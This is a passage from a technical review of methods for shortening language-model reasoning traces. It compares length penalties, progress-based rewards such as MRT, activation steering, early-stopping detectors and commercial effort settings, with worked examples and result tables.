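Toggle provides some of the best evidence that these methods work on large models, since most published experiments use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. But the comparison doesn't show how well Toggle reduces length-overfitting. Measuring that would require training one model with Toggle and another with rigid budgets, then testing both with far more tokens.

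Kimi K2.5 still averaged 25,000 tokens on AIME 2025, down from 30,000 for K2 Thinking. Gemini 3 Pro used 15,000 and scored about a point lower than Kimi K2.5. Moonshot changed much more than the length reward between the two Kimi models, so Toggle may not account for all of the reduction.

### When penalties barely shorten reasoning

In August 2026, *The Halt Vector* reported much less success with length penalties. It tested two methods on the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model: a general length penalty, and a budget for each problem that gradually tightened toward the point where the model could already answer it. Both methods shortened only the longest traces. The model did not reach a correct forced answer any sooner, and the general penalty did at least as well as every per-problem budget.

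The paper argues that a single reward for a 5,000-token trace gives the model no information about where to stop. Training on short demonstrations had a related weakness. The tokens that end the reasoning and commit to an answer made up only about 0.34% of what the model was learning to imitate, so ordinary training left length unchanged. Giving those tokens more weight shortened responses, but each percent reduction in length lowered accuracy by roughly a percentage point.

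The paper's alternative works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next:

1. The researchers averaged the activations before and after the point at which the model became confident of the correct answer. The difference is the halt vector.
2. They added this vector to the activations while the model was reasoning, and found that it stopped sooner.
3. They then trained the earlier layers to produce the same shift without outside help, starting at the earliest point where a forced answer was correct.

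The method used 24 training problems and no reinforcement learning. Across five other benchmarks, the model used about 24% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy stayed within about two points of the original. Training in an unrelated direction of the same size did not reduce token use. The method needs correct answers during training to locate the stopping points, but not afterwards.

The paper's negative results are hard to reconcile with the large savings that other groups report for the same model. The choice of baseline may be one reason. Several groups have compared Arora and Zanette's penalty with training that rewards only correctness, which separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of training. The table shows results from three of these groups, with each cell giving the change in tokens and then the change in accuracy in percentage points.

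| Study and model | Compared with the original model | Compared with correctness-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, R1-distilled 7B, MATH-500, α = 0.1 | −30% / −1.2 | −15% / −0.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues, R1-distilled 7B, seven benchmarks | −35% / −0.4 | −26% / −2.7 |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, R1-distilled 1.5B, four benchmarks | −56% / −3.2 | −10% / −1.0 |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, DeepScaleR-1.5B, four benchmarks | −37% / −3.9 | −6% / −1.2 |

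In three of the four comparisons, at least half of the saving would have occurred without a penalty. In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the 4,000-token cap on rollouts probably caused most of the saving. A penalty that adds only 6% or 10% to the saving would look ineffective in an experiment where ordinary training didn't already shorten responses.

How an algorithm handles groups of correct rollouts could explain more of the disagreement. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and no division by the standard deviation, advantages among correct rollouts differ by less than 0.05, which may be too little to change the model in a short run. Dividing by the standard deviation can make the same penalty strong enough to damage accuracy. *The Halt Vector* reports that its method doesn't beat a well-tuned length penalty, so its negative results may partly reflect tuning.

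Training with one reward per trace can save many tokens, even if such a reward can't locate the stopping point. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, both ThinkPrune and Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses by more than a third, with accuracy within a point of the original. But where the penalty applies also matters. DECS, which penalizes only the text after the answer, used 23% fewer tokens than Arora and Zanette's penalty on that model and was 1.3 points more accurate.

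## Rewarding progress instead of length

DECS gives more credit to the reasoning that leads to an answer than to the text after it. Qu and colleagues proposed a more general version of this idea earlier in 2025. Their method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), gives each stretch of reasoning a bonus based on how much it raises the model's chance of being right. A long stretch can earn a large bonus if it raises that chance enough, but a stretch that only repeats the answer earns no bonus. The name comes from meta reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a general procedure for working on new tasks over several attempts. In MRT, the attempts are successive parts of one reasoning trace.

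### From a trace to a progress bonus

MRT calculates the bonus in four steps:

1. Divide the trace into episodes. An episode is a stretch of reasoning uninterrupted by phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often begin a change of direction.
2. After each episode, sample several forced answers to estimate the model's accuracy at that point.
3. Subtract the accuracy before the episode from the accuracy after it. The difference is the episode's progress.
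4. Multiply the progress by a weight $\alpha$ and add it to the outcome reward.

If $P_j$ is forced-answer accuracy after episode $j$, and $P_0$ is accuracy before any reasoning, then

$$\text{progress}_j = P_j - P_{j-1}$$

The bonus stands in for a different quantity, cumulative regret, which Qu and colleagues actually want to minimize. Over $k$ episodes it is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(P^*_j - P_j\right)$$

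averaged over the model's traces, where $P^*_j$ is the accuracy of the best possible reasoner after $j$ episodes. Nobody knows $P^*_j$, so when the researchers measure regret they set it to 1, as if the best reasoner always solved the problem in its first episode. Here are both quantities for an invented trace of four episodes:

| Episode | What the model does | Forced-answer accuracy afterwards | Progress | Regret |
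|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.10 | | |
| 1 | sets up an equation | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | tries an approach that fails | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | finds an approach that works | 0.90 | +0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | rechecks the answer | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | +0.80 | 1.70 |

An episode makes progress if it makes a forced answer more likely to be right, even if the episode itself contains no answer, as with the first one here.

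### Long traces that stop improving

Qu and colleagues tested whether an existing model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, makes steady progress on 40 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and 30 from AIME 2024. They sampled four traces per problem with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and forced the model to give eight answers after every fifth episode on Omni-MATH and every third on AIME.

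Accuracy kept rising as the model reasoned on traces with 6 to 10 episodes, but it stopped rising and sometimes fell on traces with 41 to 45. Cutting the trace earlier, forcing several answers from that point and taking a majority vote did better than letting the trace continue. This surprised the researchers, because the model could have run such a vote inside its own trace without any new knowledge.

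They also compared the long traces with direct answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model built on the same base, and the direct answers did better too. But they counted the conventional model as successful if any of its attempts was right. The majority vote is the fairer comparison, because a user without an answer key couldn't tell which attempt was right.

The traces with 41 to 45 episodes are unusual. They had to fit into 8,192 tokens, so their episodes averaged fewer than 200 tokens, which means the model was constantly changing direction. They probably come mainly from problems that were hard for the model. There can't have been many of them, since there were only 160 Omni-MATH traces of all lengths.

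The results are also weak evidence about outcome rewards, because this model learned only by imitating R1, which was trained with those rewards. It may have copied R1's reasoning patterns, but it may also have learned to write "Wait" without learning when changing approach is useful. Training the same model with different rewards would be a better test.

### How MRT trains a model

In the reinforcement-learning version of MRT, the model writes part of a trace and stops after a random number of episodes. It then produces several rollouts from that point, half of which continue reasoning while the other half answer immediately. The slides by Qu and colleagues give an example in which the immediate answers are right half the time. A continuation with outcome reward $r$ then gets

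$$r' = r + \alpha\,(r - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a right continuation gets 1.5 and a wrong one gets −0.5.

This bonus has no effect if GRPO compares the continuations only with each other. Two right and two wrong continuations get rewards of 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without the bonus. Progress can therefore affect training only if the group also includes the immediate answers, or if the program skips the normalization. The paper describes the first method in its main text, which normalizes rewards across all the rollouts, and the second in its pseudocode, which uses the adjusted reward in place of the advantage.

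If the group includes both rollouts that continue reasoning and rollouts that answer immediately, the model can learn whether continuing is worthwhile. Say all four continuations are right and two of the four immediate answers are wrong. Each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so continuing averages +0.58 and stopping averages −0.58. If all eight rollouts are right, every advantage is zero, and training doesn't favor stopping even if the continuations are ten times as long.

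MRT also has a version based on STaR, a method that trains a model to imitate its own successful solutions. The researchers sample 20 forced answers at each cut in a trace and find the cut with the highest accuracy. They discard everything after that cut and train on the shortened trace if it leads to a right answer. In the four-episode example, this could remove the recheck. Unlike the bonus, this version shortens the training examples directly.

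### Small gains in accuracy

Qu and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO and with MRT, using the same problems for both methods. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues describe MRT's gain as two to three times that of outcome-reward training. The ratio is correct, since MRT gained 1.4 points against GRPO's 0.5 on one model and 2.2 against 1.1 on the other. But the absolute differences are only 0.9 and 1.1 points, and on DeepScaleR more than half of the difference came from the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Their abstract in the ICML proceedings omits the ratio.

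Both starting models had already learned a lot from reinforcement learning or from a model trained with it, so small gains are unsurprising. MRT compares well with the length penalty, which lowered DeepScaleR's average by 3.7 points.

The researchers report that MRT is 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as outcome-reward training. To measure this, they took majority votes over one to ten complete solutions and plotted accuracy against total tokens. Higher accuracy per solution can therefore improve token efficiency even if no solution gets shorter. During training on AIME problems, responses averaged around 5,000 tokens under both methods and were only slightly shorter under MRT.

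In a more structured experiment, Llama models wrote a solution, looked for a mistake in it, and returned to an earlier step to correct it. When each model wrote a long series of these corrections, the one trained with GRPO needed 1.6 times as many tokens as the one trained with MRT.

### Regret beyond the training budget

MRT also aims to keep a model making progress when it has more tokens than it had in training. The researchers measured regret on AIME 2025 up to the training budget of 16,384 tokens, then appended "Wait" and similar phrases to keep the models reasoning, up to 32,768 tokens. To compare models whose episodes differ in length, they replaced the sum over episodes with the average shortfall from perfect accuracy across the token budget. MRT had the lowest regret at every budget, including those beyond the training limit.

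However, this measure carries an early lead forward. If one model is 4 points more accurate up to 16,384 tokens and the two are equal from there to 32,768, the first still leads by 2 points in average accuracy over the whole range. The paper's accuracy curves suggest something like this happened. The reinforcement-learning version of MRT started higher, but all the DeepScaleR models improved similarly when made to continue. The STaR version did improve more than its rivals for up to six continuations, but its accuracy dropped at eight.

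MRT improved how models used tokens within the training budget, but there is weaker evidence that it taught them to use a larger budget better.

### DeepScaleR's growing budget

A developer can also encourage progress by changing the token budget during training. Luo, Tan and colleagues started training DeepScaleR with a budget of 8,000 tokens, then raised it to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. They did this mainly to save computing time. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training recipe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours, while theirs took 3,800.

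According to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a later model card from the same team, AIME accuracy reached 33%, 38% and 43% in the three stages. During the first stage, responses became shorter while accuracy rose. Qu and colleagues found that the model from the end of this stage had lower regret than the 16,000-token model at nearly every budget. They conclude that starting with a small budget implicitly trains a model to make progress.

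The 8,000-token model had lower regret but also lower final accuracy, 33% against 38%. This is possible because regret depends on accuracy at small budgets as well as at the end. A user with a large token budget would still want the later model. The tight limit alone could explain the shorter responses.

In a later post, Setlur and Kumar, who co-wrote the MRT paper, caution that training with a short budget may not teach a model anything new. When the budget is under 8,192 tokens, the training data is narrow and the reward is 1 or 0, reinforcement learning can raise the reward just by making the model's existing successful solutions more probable. The completions then become shorter and less varied, and such models often do poorly on contests that require trying several strategies. One example they give of narrow data is a training set of only AIME problems, which is what MRT used for DeepScaleR.

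### Why progress puts no price on tokens

When we add up progress over a trace, the intermediate accuracies cancel:

$$(P_1 - P_0) + (P_2 - P_1) + \cdots + (P_n - P_{n-1}) = P_n - P_0$$

This is a telescoping sum, which in the four-episode example equals 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A trace that reached 0.90 in its first episode and spent the other three rechecking would also total 0.80, although its regret would be 0.40 instead of 1.70. A trace that took forty episodes to reach 0.90 would get the same bonus. Total progress therefore doesn't capture how soon the model becomes accurate, the information that makes regret useful here.

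Adding the bonus to the expected outcome reward gives

$$P_n + \alpha(P_n - P_0) = (1+\alpha)P_n - \alpha P_0$$

For a given problem and a fixed way of forcing answers, $P_0$ is the same for every trace, so the total ranks strategies exactly as the outcome reward does. Under either reward, a long check that adds one percentage point of accuracy is still worth including.

This is a case of a general result about potential-based reward shaping. A trainer assigns each state a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and gives a bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

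$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such a bonus doesn't change which policies are best. The intermediate potentials cancel, so a model can't gain by going in circles. One that abandons a right answer and then returns to it loses as much progress as it regains.

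*TACO* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, points out that a change in the correctness of a forced answer has this form, with $\gamma = 1$. It adds that the theorem is only a guide when GRPO normalizes the rewards, because normalization changes them again.

MRT doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. In MRT the final potential is $P_n$, the model's accuracy at the end. This is harmless because the outcome reward already measures final accuracy, and the bonus only gives it more weight.

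MRT's potential also changes as the model learns, because the same model gives the forced answers. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the result still holds when the potential changes, but *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly and recommends a fixed potential.

The theorem describes the best policy, not how training reaches it. If training credits each part of a trace only with the reward that follows it, rechecking a settled answer gets about zero credit. Under GRPO, the recheck shares the credit for the whole successful rollout. With the first method, a progress bonus could stop training from accidentally reinforcing redundant text, but it still wouldn't train the model to remove redundant text it already writes.

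Qi and colleagues also object that MRT is greedy. Its general formula rewards each episode only for its own progress, so the failed approach in episode 2 gets a negative bonus even if it led the model to the one that worked. Rewarding episodes this way avoids the telescoping sum but can discourage exploration. In practice, Qu and colleagues applied the bonus to the whole trace, which avoids the greedy credit but brings back the telescoping sum.

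This leaves few ways for MRT to shorten traces. Rollouts must finish within the token limit, the model can learn to stop where more reasoning would lower its accuracy, and the STaR version shortens its training examples. The researchers observed a slight reduction in length, which fits this analysis.

### Adding a price for delay

*SHAPE* (2026) starts from the same problem. Its reward is a potential difference, but the discount factor $\gamma$ gets smaller as a segment of reasoning gets longer. If a long segment has a discount factor of 0.95 and leaves the model's confidence unchanged at 0.1, it gets 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.005. At a confidence of 0.9, it gets −0.045. The penalty is therefore nine times as large at the higher confidence, whereas a flat penalty per token would be the same in both cases.

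Dai, Yang and Si (2025), in *S-GRPO*, put the price into the order of the answers. Instead of comparing several traces, they sample one, cut it at eight random points, and force an answer at each. The first right answer along the trace earns 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. Wrong answers earn nothing. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, as in this example with four cuts and the complete trace:

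| Answer | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | wrong | 0 | −0.375 |
| Second cut | right | 1 | +0.625 |
| Third cut | right | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| Fourth cut | right | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Complete trace | right | 0.125 | −0.25 |

The complete trace has a negative advantage even though its answer is right. Unlike with a penalty on whole rollouts, this happens only when the model could already have answered correctly from an earlier part of the same trace. A lucky early guess can still make the advantage negative when it shouldn't be, because the model is forced to answer only once at each cut.

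Dai and colleagues tested four models on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond. Each cell gives average tokens and accuracy.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Arora and Zanette's penalty | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 9,147 / 70.0% | 9,248 / 76.0% | 3,700 / 74.5% | 3,556 / 76.1% |
| R1-distilled 14B | 5,727 / 80.4% | 6,809 / 79.2% | 3,699 / 77.2% | 3,253 / 81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,293 / 81.9% | 8,150 / 82.3% | 4,914 / 82.6% | 4,922 / 84.3% |
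| Qwen3-14B | 7,251 / 84.4% | 7,521 / 85.5% | 4,604 / 84.5% | 4,322 / 85.8% |

S-GRPO saved about as many tokens as the length penalty and was 1.3 to 3.8 points more accurate. On two of the models, it was only slightly more accurate than GRPO. On the R1-distilled 14B model, a single odd score lowered GRPO's average. The model scored 84.0% on MATH-500 after GRPO training, down from 93.5% before.

An ablation on Qwen3-8B comes close to directly testing the telescoping argument. When every right answer along the trace earned a reward of 1, the trained model averaged 8,179 tokens, almost the same as with GRPO. Rewarding intermediate answers did not reduce length until earlier answers earned more. When only the earliest right answer earned a reward, the average fell to 4,390 tokens, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 69.6%, compared with 77.3% under the halving rule. Too strong a preference for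 early answers seems to reduce accuracy on hard problems, as a heavy length penalty does.

### Rewarding accuracy at every budget

Qu and colleagues introduced progress because they couldn't calculate the best reasoner's accuracy, $P^*_j$. For a fixed set of cuts, however, $P^*_j$ doesn't depend on the model being trained, so they could minimize regret without knowing it, by maximizing the sum of the $P_j$.

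Qi and colleagues do essentially this in AnytimeReasoner, which trains a model to answer well at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The reward is a weighted average of accuracy at the four limits, and it doesn't telescope. With equal weights, a trace earns 0.75 if the model can answer correctly after 3,000 tokens of it, and 0.25 if the model needs 7,000. A trace that ends early is scored at its final accuracy for all the later limits.

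This reward favors early answers without encouraging the model to give up. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being right at the first three limits and a 60% chance at 8,000 tokens. If it continues to the end, its expected reward is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.60)/4, or about 0.19. If it stops at 2,000 tokens, its expected reward is 0.05. Stopping can raise the reward only if further reasoning would make the answer worse, whereas under a length penalty it can raise the reward just by saving tokens.

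The reward can still lead a model to commit too early to a less accurate approach. A quick method that is right half the time by 2,000 tokens and never improves earns 0.50, while a slow method that has no chance until 8,000 tokens and is then right 90% of the time earns only 0.225. The reward also penalizes reaching an answer late but doesn't discourage rechecking once accuracy has stopped changing.

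In the main experiment, any such loss was too small to matter. The table shows the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column averages over 32 token budgets of up to 8,000.

| Training | With 8,000 tokens | Average over budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 52.7% | 44.9% |
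| AnytimeReasoner, larger budgets weighted more | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Rewarding all four limits equally accounts for 1.1 points of the 3.0-point lead over GRPO when scores are averaged over budgets, but it lowered the score at the full budget by 0.2 points. In a separate ablation, adding only the intermediate rewards to GRPO clearly shortened traces and improved accuracy. Length penalties also shortened traces but reduced accuracy.

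Qi and colleagues also claim a higher score than MRT on AIME 2024, 32.7% against 30.3%. This isn't good evidence for intermediate rewards, because their score comes from the version rewarded only at 8,000 tokens. They also trained on about 40,000 problems, ten times as many as MRT used for the same starting model.

### Progress combined with a length penalty

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use progress to decide where a length penalty should fall. Their method, SwAP, divides a trace into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, it measures the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. If $\ell_k$ is this value after step $k$, the step's progress reward is

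$$\Delta_k = \max\Big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Big)$$

so a step earns something only if it takes the model beyond its previous best. These rewards telescope too, to the highest value in the trace minus the starting value.

The penalty applies to correct responses that are longer than the median correct response to the same problem. A correct response 50% longer than the median gets a total penalty of 0.5, and the program assigns more of that penalty to the steps that raised the log-probability least.

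Li and colleagues checked their measure of progress on 570 correct traces by deleting a late step and having the model continue from what remained. Deleting a step with high progress lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, a random step by 5.5, and a step with low progress by 1.3. Their measure therefore does identify reasoning the model needs.

They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model with different parts of the reward. The averages cover six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

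| Reward | Length penalty | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 9,988 | 42.3% |
| Outcome | on the whole trace | 5,146 | 42.6% |
| Progress | none | 5,205 | 40.9% |
| Outcome and progress | none | 6,613 | 45.7% |
| Outcome and progress | fixed amount per step | 2,930 | 42.7% |
| Outcome and progress | spread evenly over steps | 5,499 | 46.3% |
| Outcome and progress | mainly on steps with little progress | 4,367 | 46.5% |

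Penalizing steps that made little progress cut token use by 21% compared with spreading the penalty evenly, with about the same accuracy. A fixed penalty for every step cut token use the most but lost most of the accuracy gain.

The two versions without a penalty also used far fewer tokens than the original model, which seems to contradict the telescoping argument. One reason is that training capped rollouts at 12,000 tokens, less than the original model's average on AIME. Another is that SwAP subtracts the average step reward from each step's reward. If four steps earn 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0, the average is 0.2, so each step that makes no progress ends up at −0.2. Each extra step of rechecking then lowers the total, so the subtraction acts like a small penalty per step. The experiment has no run with an outcome reward alone, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

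Such a run does exist for the larger Qwen3-14B. GRPO raised its average accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4% and cut its responses from 8,325 tokens to 6,975. SwAP reached 77.6% with 4,324 tokens. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from ordinary GRPO training, while SwAP used 38% fewer tokens than GRPO.

Qu and colleagues also wanted to reward failed attempts that were on the right track, but these methods do little to achieve that. SwAP gives progress rewards only to correct responses. The formula in MRT's slides gives the same reward to two failed continuations of the same partial trace, even if one came closer to a solution.

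### The cost of the extra answers

Measuring progress by forcing answers can take a lot of computation. MRT's STaR version samples 20 answers at every cut, so a trace with 40 episodes needs about 800 answers. If each answer took 300 tokens, evaluating a trace of perhaps 8,000 tokens would take 240,000. The reinforcement-learning version uses less computation because it measures accuracy at only one random point per trace, but it still needs a second set of rollouts. Qu and colleagues left their 7-billion-parameter model out of those experiments because of the computation required. They expect MRT to beat outcome-reward training even when both use the same total computation, but they didn't test this.

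Later methods use less compute. AnytimeReasoner forces four answers at each of four limits and allows 128 tokens for each answer, which adds at most 2,048 tokens to a trace of up to 8,000. With an implementation that reuses the shared reasoning, total training time rose by less than 10% over GRPO. S-GRPO generates one full trace per problem and then generates answers from points where that trace is cut off, whereas GRPO would generate several full traces. SwAP generates no extra answers, because it only needs the probability of a known answer. This works best when the answer is a short, fixed string and is less suited to programs or proofs, which can take many correct forms.

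## Stopping rules and effort settings in use

After training, a model normally ends its own reasoning. An operator can also run a program that ends it sooner, and users of commercial models can choose a level of effort. With each approach, the reasoning can run too long, which wastes tokens, or end before the model reaches the right answer.

### A stopping signal that ordinary sampling misses

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that reasoning models can already tell when they are done, and that ordinary sampling hides this. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time, at random, from the probabilities the model assigns. Their method, SAGE (Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning), compares several partial traces instead:

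1. It keeps $m$ partial traces for one problem and samples $2m$ possible next steps for each.
2. It scores every extended trace and keeps the $m$ best.
3. It repeats this until a step ends with the marker that closes the trace, then has the model write its answer.

The score is the average log-probability of all the tokens so far,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. A trace of any length scores −0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and −0.36 if every token had a probability of 0.7.

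The researchers first tested a version that branches at every token instead of every step. They ran the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on 100 MATH-500 problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,126 |
| Search by next-token probability | 79% | 1,712 |
| The same, ending only where the closing marker is among the likelier candidates | 89% | 2,176 |
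| Search by whole-trace score | 92% | 2,213 |

Searching by next-token probability alone made the model stop too early. Scoring the whole trace made it briefer and more accurate than ordinary sampling did, although the eight-point gain amounts to only eight problems. On the traces with the best whole-trace scores, the closing marker consistently ranked first as soon as it appeared among the candidates. It ranked lower when the search considered only the next token.

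The signal that the reasoning is finished is therefore clear in traces where the model was confident throughout, but this doesn't show that it can be detected partway through an ordinary, rambling trace. The search selects better reasoning as well as earlier endings, so stopping alone doesn't explain the gain in accuracy.

SAGE mainly shortened responses on MATH-500 and with the weaker of two small models, while it mainly raised accuracy on the harder AMC 2023 problems and with the stronger model. Its main risk is stopping early on a wrong approach in which the model has high confidence, because the score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A shorter trace can also take more computation to produce, because with $m = 2$ each round samples eight steps and keeps only two.

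### Training the signal in

Huang and colleagues use the search during training to avoid running it for every user. In SAGE-RL, two of the eight rollouts on each problem come from SAGE and six from ordinary sampling. The reward stays the same.

Suppose both SAGE rollouts and three of the six ordinary ones are right. Under GRPO, each right rollout gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The SAGE rollouts then average +0.77 and the ordinary ones −0.26, so training moves the model toward SAGE's solutions. If those solutions are also shorter, responses shrink without any length penalty. This effect disappears when all eight rollouts are right.

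The table gives average tokens and accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with SAGE rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B, MATH-500 | 4,882 / 83.2% | 3,907 / 83.6% | 2,915 / 84.8% |
| R1-distilled 7B, MATH-500 | 3,871 / 91.6% | 3,219 / 92.0% | 2,141 / 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 5,640 / 94.4% | 4,470 / 93.6% | 3,015 / 95.0% |
| R1-distilled 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 11,669 / 20.9% | 8,263 / 24.1% | 7,479 / 26.5% |
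| R1-distilled 7B, AIME 2025 | 12,540 / 37.1% | 10,123 / 38.4% | 6,583 / 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 18,342 / 67.3% | 13,981 / 66.6% | 10,052 / 66.6% |

Adding SAGE rollouts saved 9% to 35% of the tokens that ordinary GRPO used, with about the same or higher accuracy. But much of the total saving came from ordinary GRPO, including more than half of Qwen3-8B's saving on AIME 2025. These results show no sign that SAGE-RL made models give up on hard problems, since accuracy on AIME 2025 was at most half a point below ordinary GRPO's. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAGE's search lengthened training from 27.1 hours to 30.2.

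### A detector that reads the model's internal states

The Halt Vector experiments changed a model's internal activations to make it stop. ROM (Real-time Overthinking Mitigation) only reads them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, a paper from March that they revised in October, attach a small detector to a model and leave the model itself unchanged. They train the detector as follows:

1. GPT-4o divides 284 written solutions to MATH-500 problems into separate attempts and checks each attempt's answer.
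2. Every token up to the end of the first correct attempt gets the label "efficient", and every later token gets the label "overthinking".
3. The researchers run these solutions through the model they want to monitor, and train the detector to predict the labels from the model's activations.

In use, the detector scores each new token from 0 to 1. When a score passes 0.5, the program cuts the trace back to the end of a sentence or line, adds a prompt for the final answer, and lets the model write a brief conclusion. The detector doesn't need the correct answer at this stage.

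A detector could succeed by recognizing phrases that usually end a solution. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the ends of right and wrong attempts, which use similar phrases. A simple classifier on the model's activations gave an average overthinking score of 0.80 after right attempts and 0.36 after wrong ones, so the activations carry some information about correctness.

The detector could also learn the shortcut of treating any second attempt as waste, because the first attempt was right in 273 of the 284 training solutions. The researchers therefore added artificial examples in which a wrong attempt comes before a right one. They then tested the detector on 15 natural traces in which the model corrected its own mistake. ROM cut off 10 of them before the first correct solution when trained without the added examples, and 2 when trained with them.

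Across five models and five benchmarks, ROM shortened responses by 45% on average. Accuracy was at least as high as without it in 22 of the 25 combinations. The threshold controls the balance between stopping late and stopping early, as these results for Qwen3-8B on 100 MATH-500 problems show:

| Threshold | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 4,569 | 90.3% |
| 0.7 | 3,036 | 91.0% |
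| 0.6 | 2,716 | 90.7% |
| 0.5 | 2,412 | 90.7% |
| 0.4 | 1,909 | 89.1% |

When the researchers kept the same share of each trace but cut at a fixed point regardless of content, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 15.0 points, so the position of the cut matters. They also trained a version that treats the first check after a correct answer as useful. It wrote 36.6% more tokens and gained only 0.25 points, so the first check rarely changed the result on these benchmarks.

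Other rules in the same comparison tend to stop either too early or too late. One stops the model when its average confidence in its tokens passes a threshold. This cut Qwen3-8B's responses to 1,105 tokens, but accuracy fell to 70.0%. Dynasor, which waits until the model's intermediate answer is stable, tends to stop late. On MATH-500, its rule took effect in 83.3% of responses, but it did so before the model had nearly finished in only 25.7%. ROM did so in 82.7%.

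These tests show little about early stopping on the hardest problems, because every run was limited to 8,192 tokens. Without ROM, Qwen3-8B solved 27.0% of AIME 2025 problems under that limit, but 67.3% in Huang and colleagues' tests, where its responses averaged 18,342 tokens. With a higher limit, ROM might cut off some long searches that would have succeeded. ROM can also step in late on problems the model can't solve, because its training labels come only from solutions that reach a correct answer. In seven of eight settings, it stepped in less often on problems the model never solved than on the rest.

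### Tokens saved against accuracy lost

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues calculated the most tokens that different kinds of stopping rule could save. They used the forced answers from their measurements of overthinking to find the choices that would give the highest accuracy for each kind of rule and average token budget. Reasoning to the end gave 72.3% accuracy.

| Kind of rule | What it chooses | Share of normal reasoning tokens needed to match 72.3% | Highest possible accuracy | Share of tokens needed for that accuracy |
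|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | 73% | 94.2% |
| Fixed budget | a token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% | 87.2% |
| Early exit | a stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% | 58.6% |

The order follows from the definitions, because routing is the same as choosing a limit of zero or a very large one, and early exit can reproduce any fixed limit. The size of the gaps is more informative. When a model answered one question 16 times, the share of each trace that came after its most accurate point differed by about 20 percentage points between two attempts. A limit that suits one attempt can therefore stop another too early or too late.

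No practical rule can reach these figures, because the calculation uses the answer key. It also picks the best of many noisy measurements, which probably overstates the results for early exit most, because early exit has the most points to choose from. The calculation counts only reasoning tokens and leaves out any working in the forced answers.

The researchers also tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell below the best possible results for their kind:

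- ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether reasoning will help. If it underestimates a problem, the model gets no reasoning at all, and if it overestimates one, the model writes a full trace.
- Predictive Scheduling sets a token limit from the question. It risks stopping early on an attempt that takes an unusually slow route, and it can't react to what the model writes.
- ThinkBrake stops when the closing marker is nearly as probable as the likeliest other token. A loose setting stops early. A strict one stops late, because a good ordinary trace may never make the marker probable enough, as Huang and colleagues' results suggest.

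### Effort settings on commercial models

Users of closed models can't install a detector, but they can usually choose an effort level. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model supports only some of them. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to medium and doesn't accept none or minimal.

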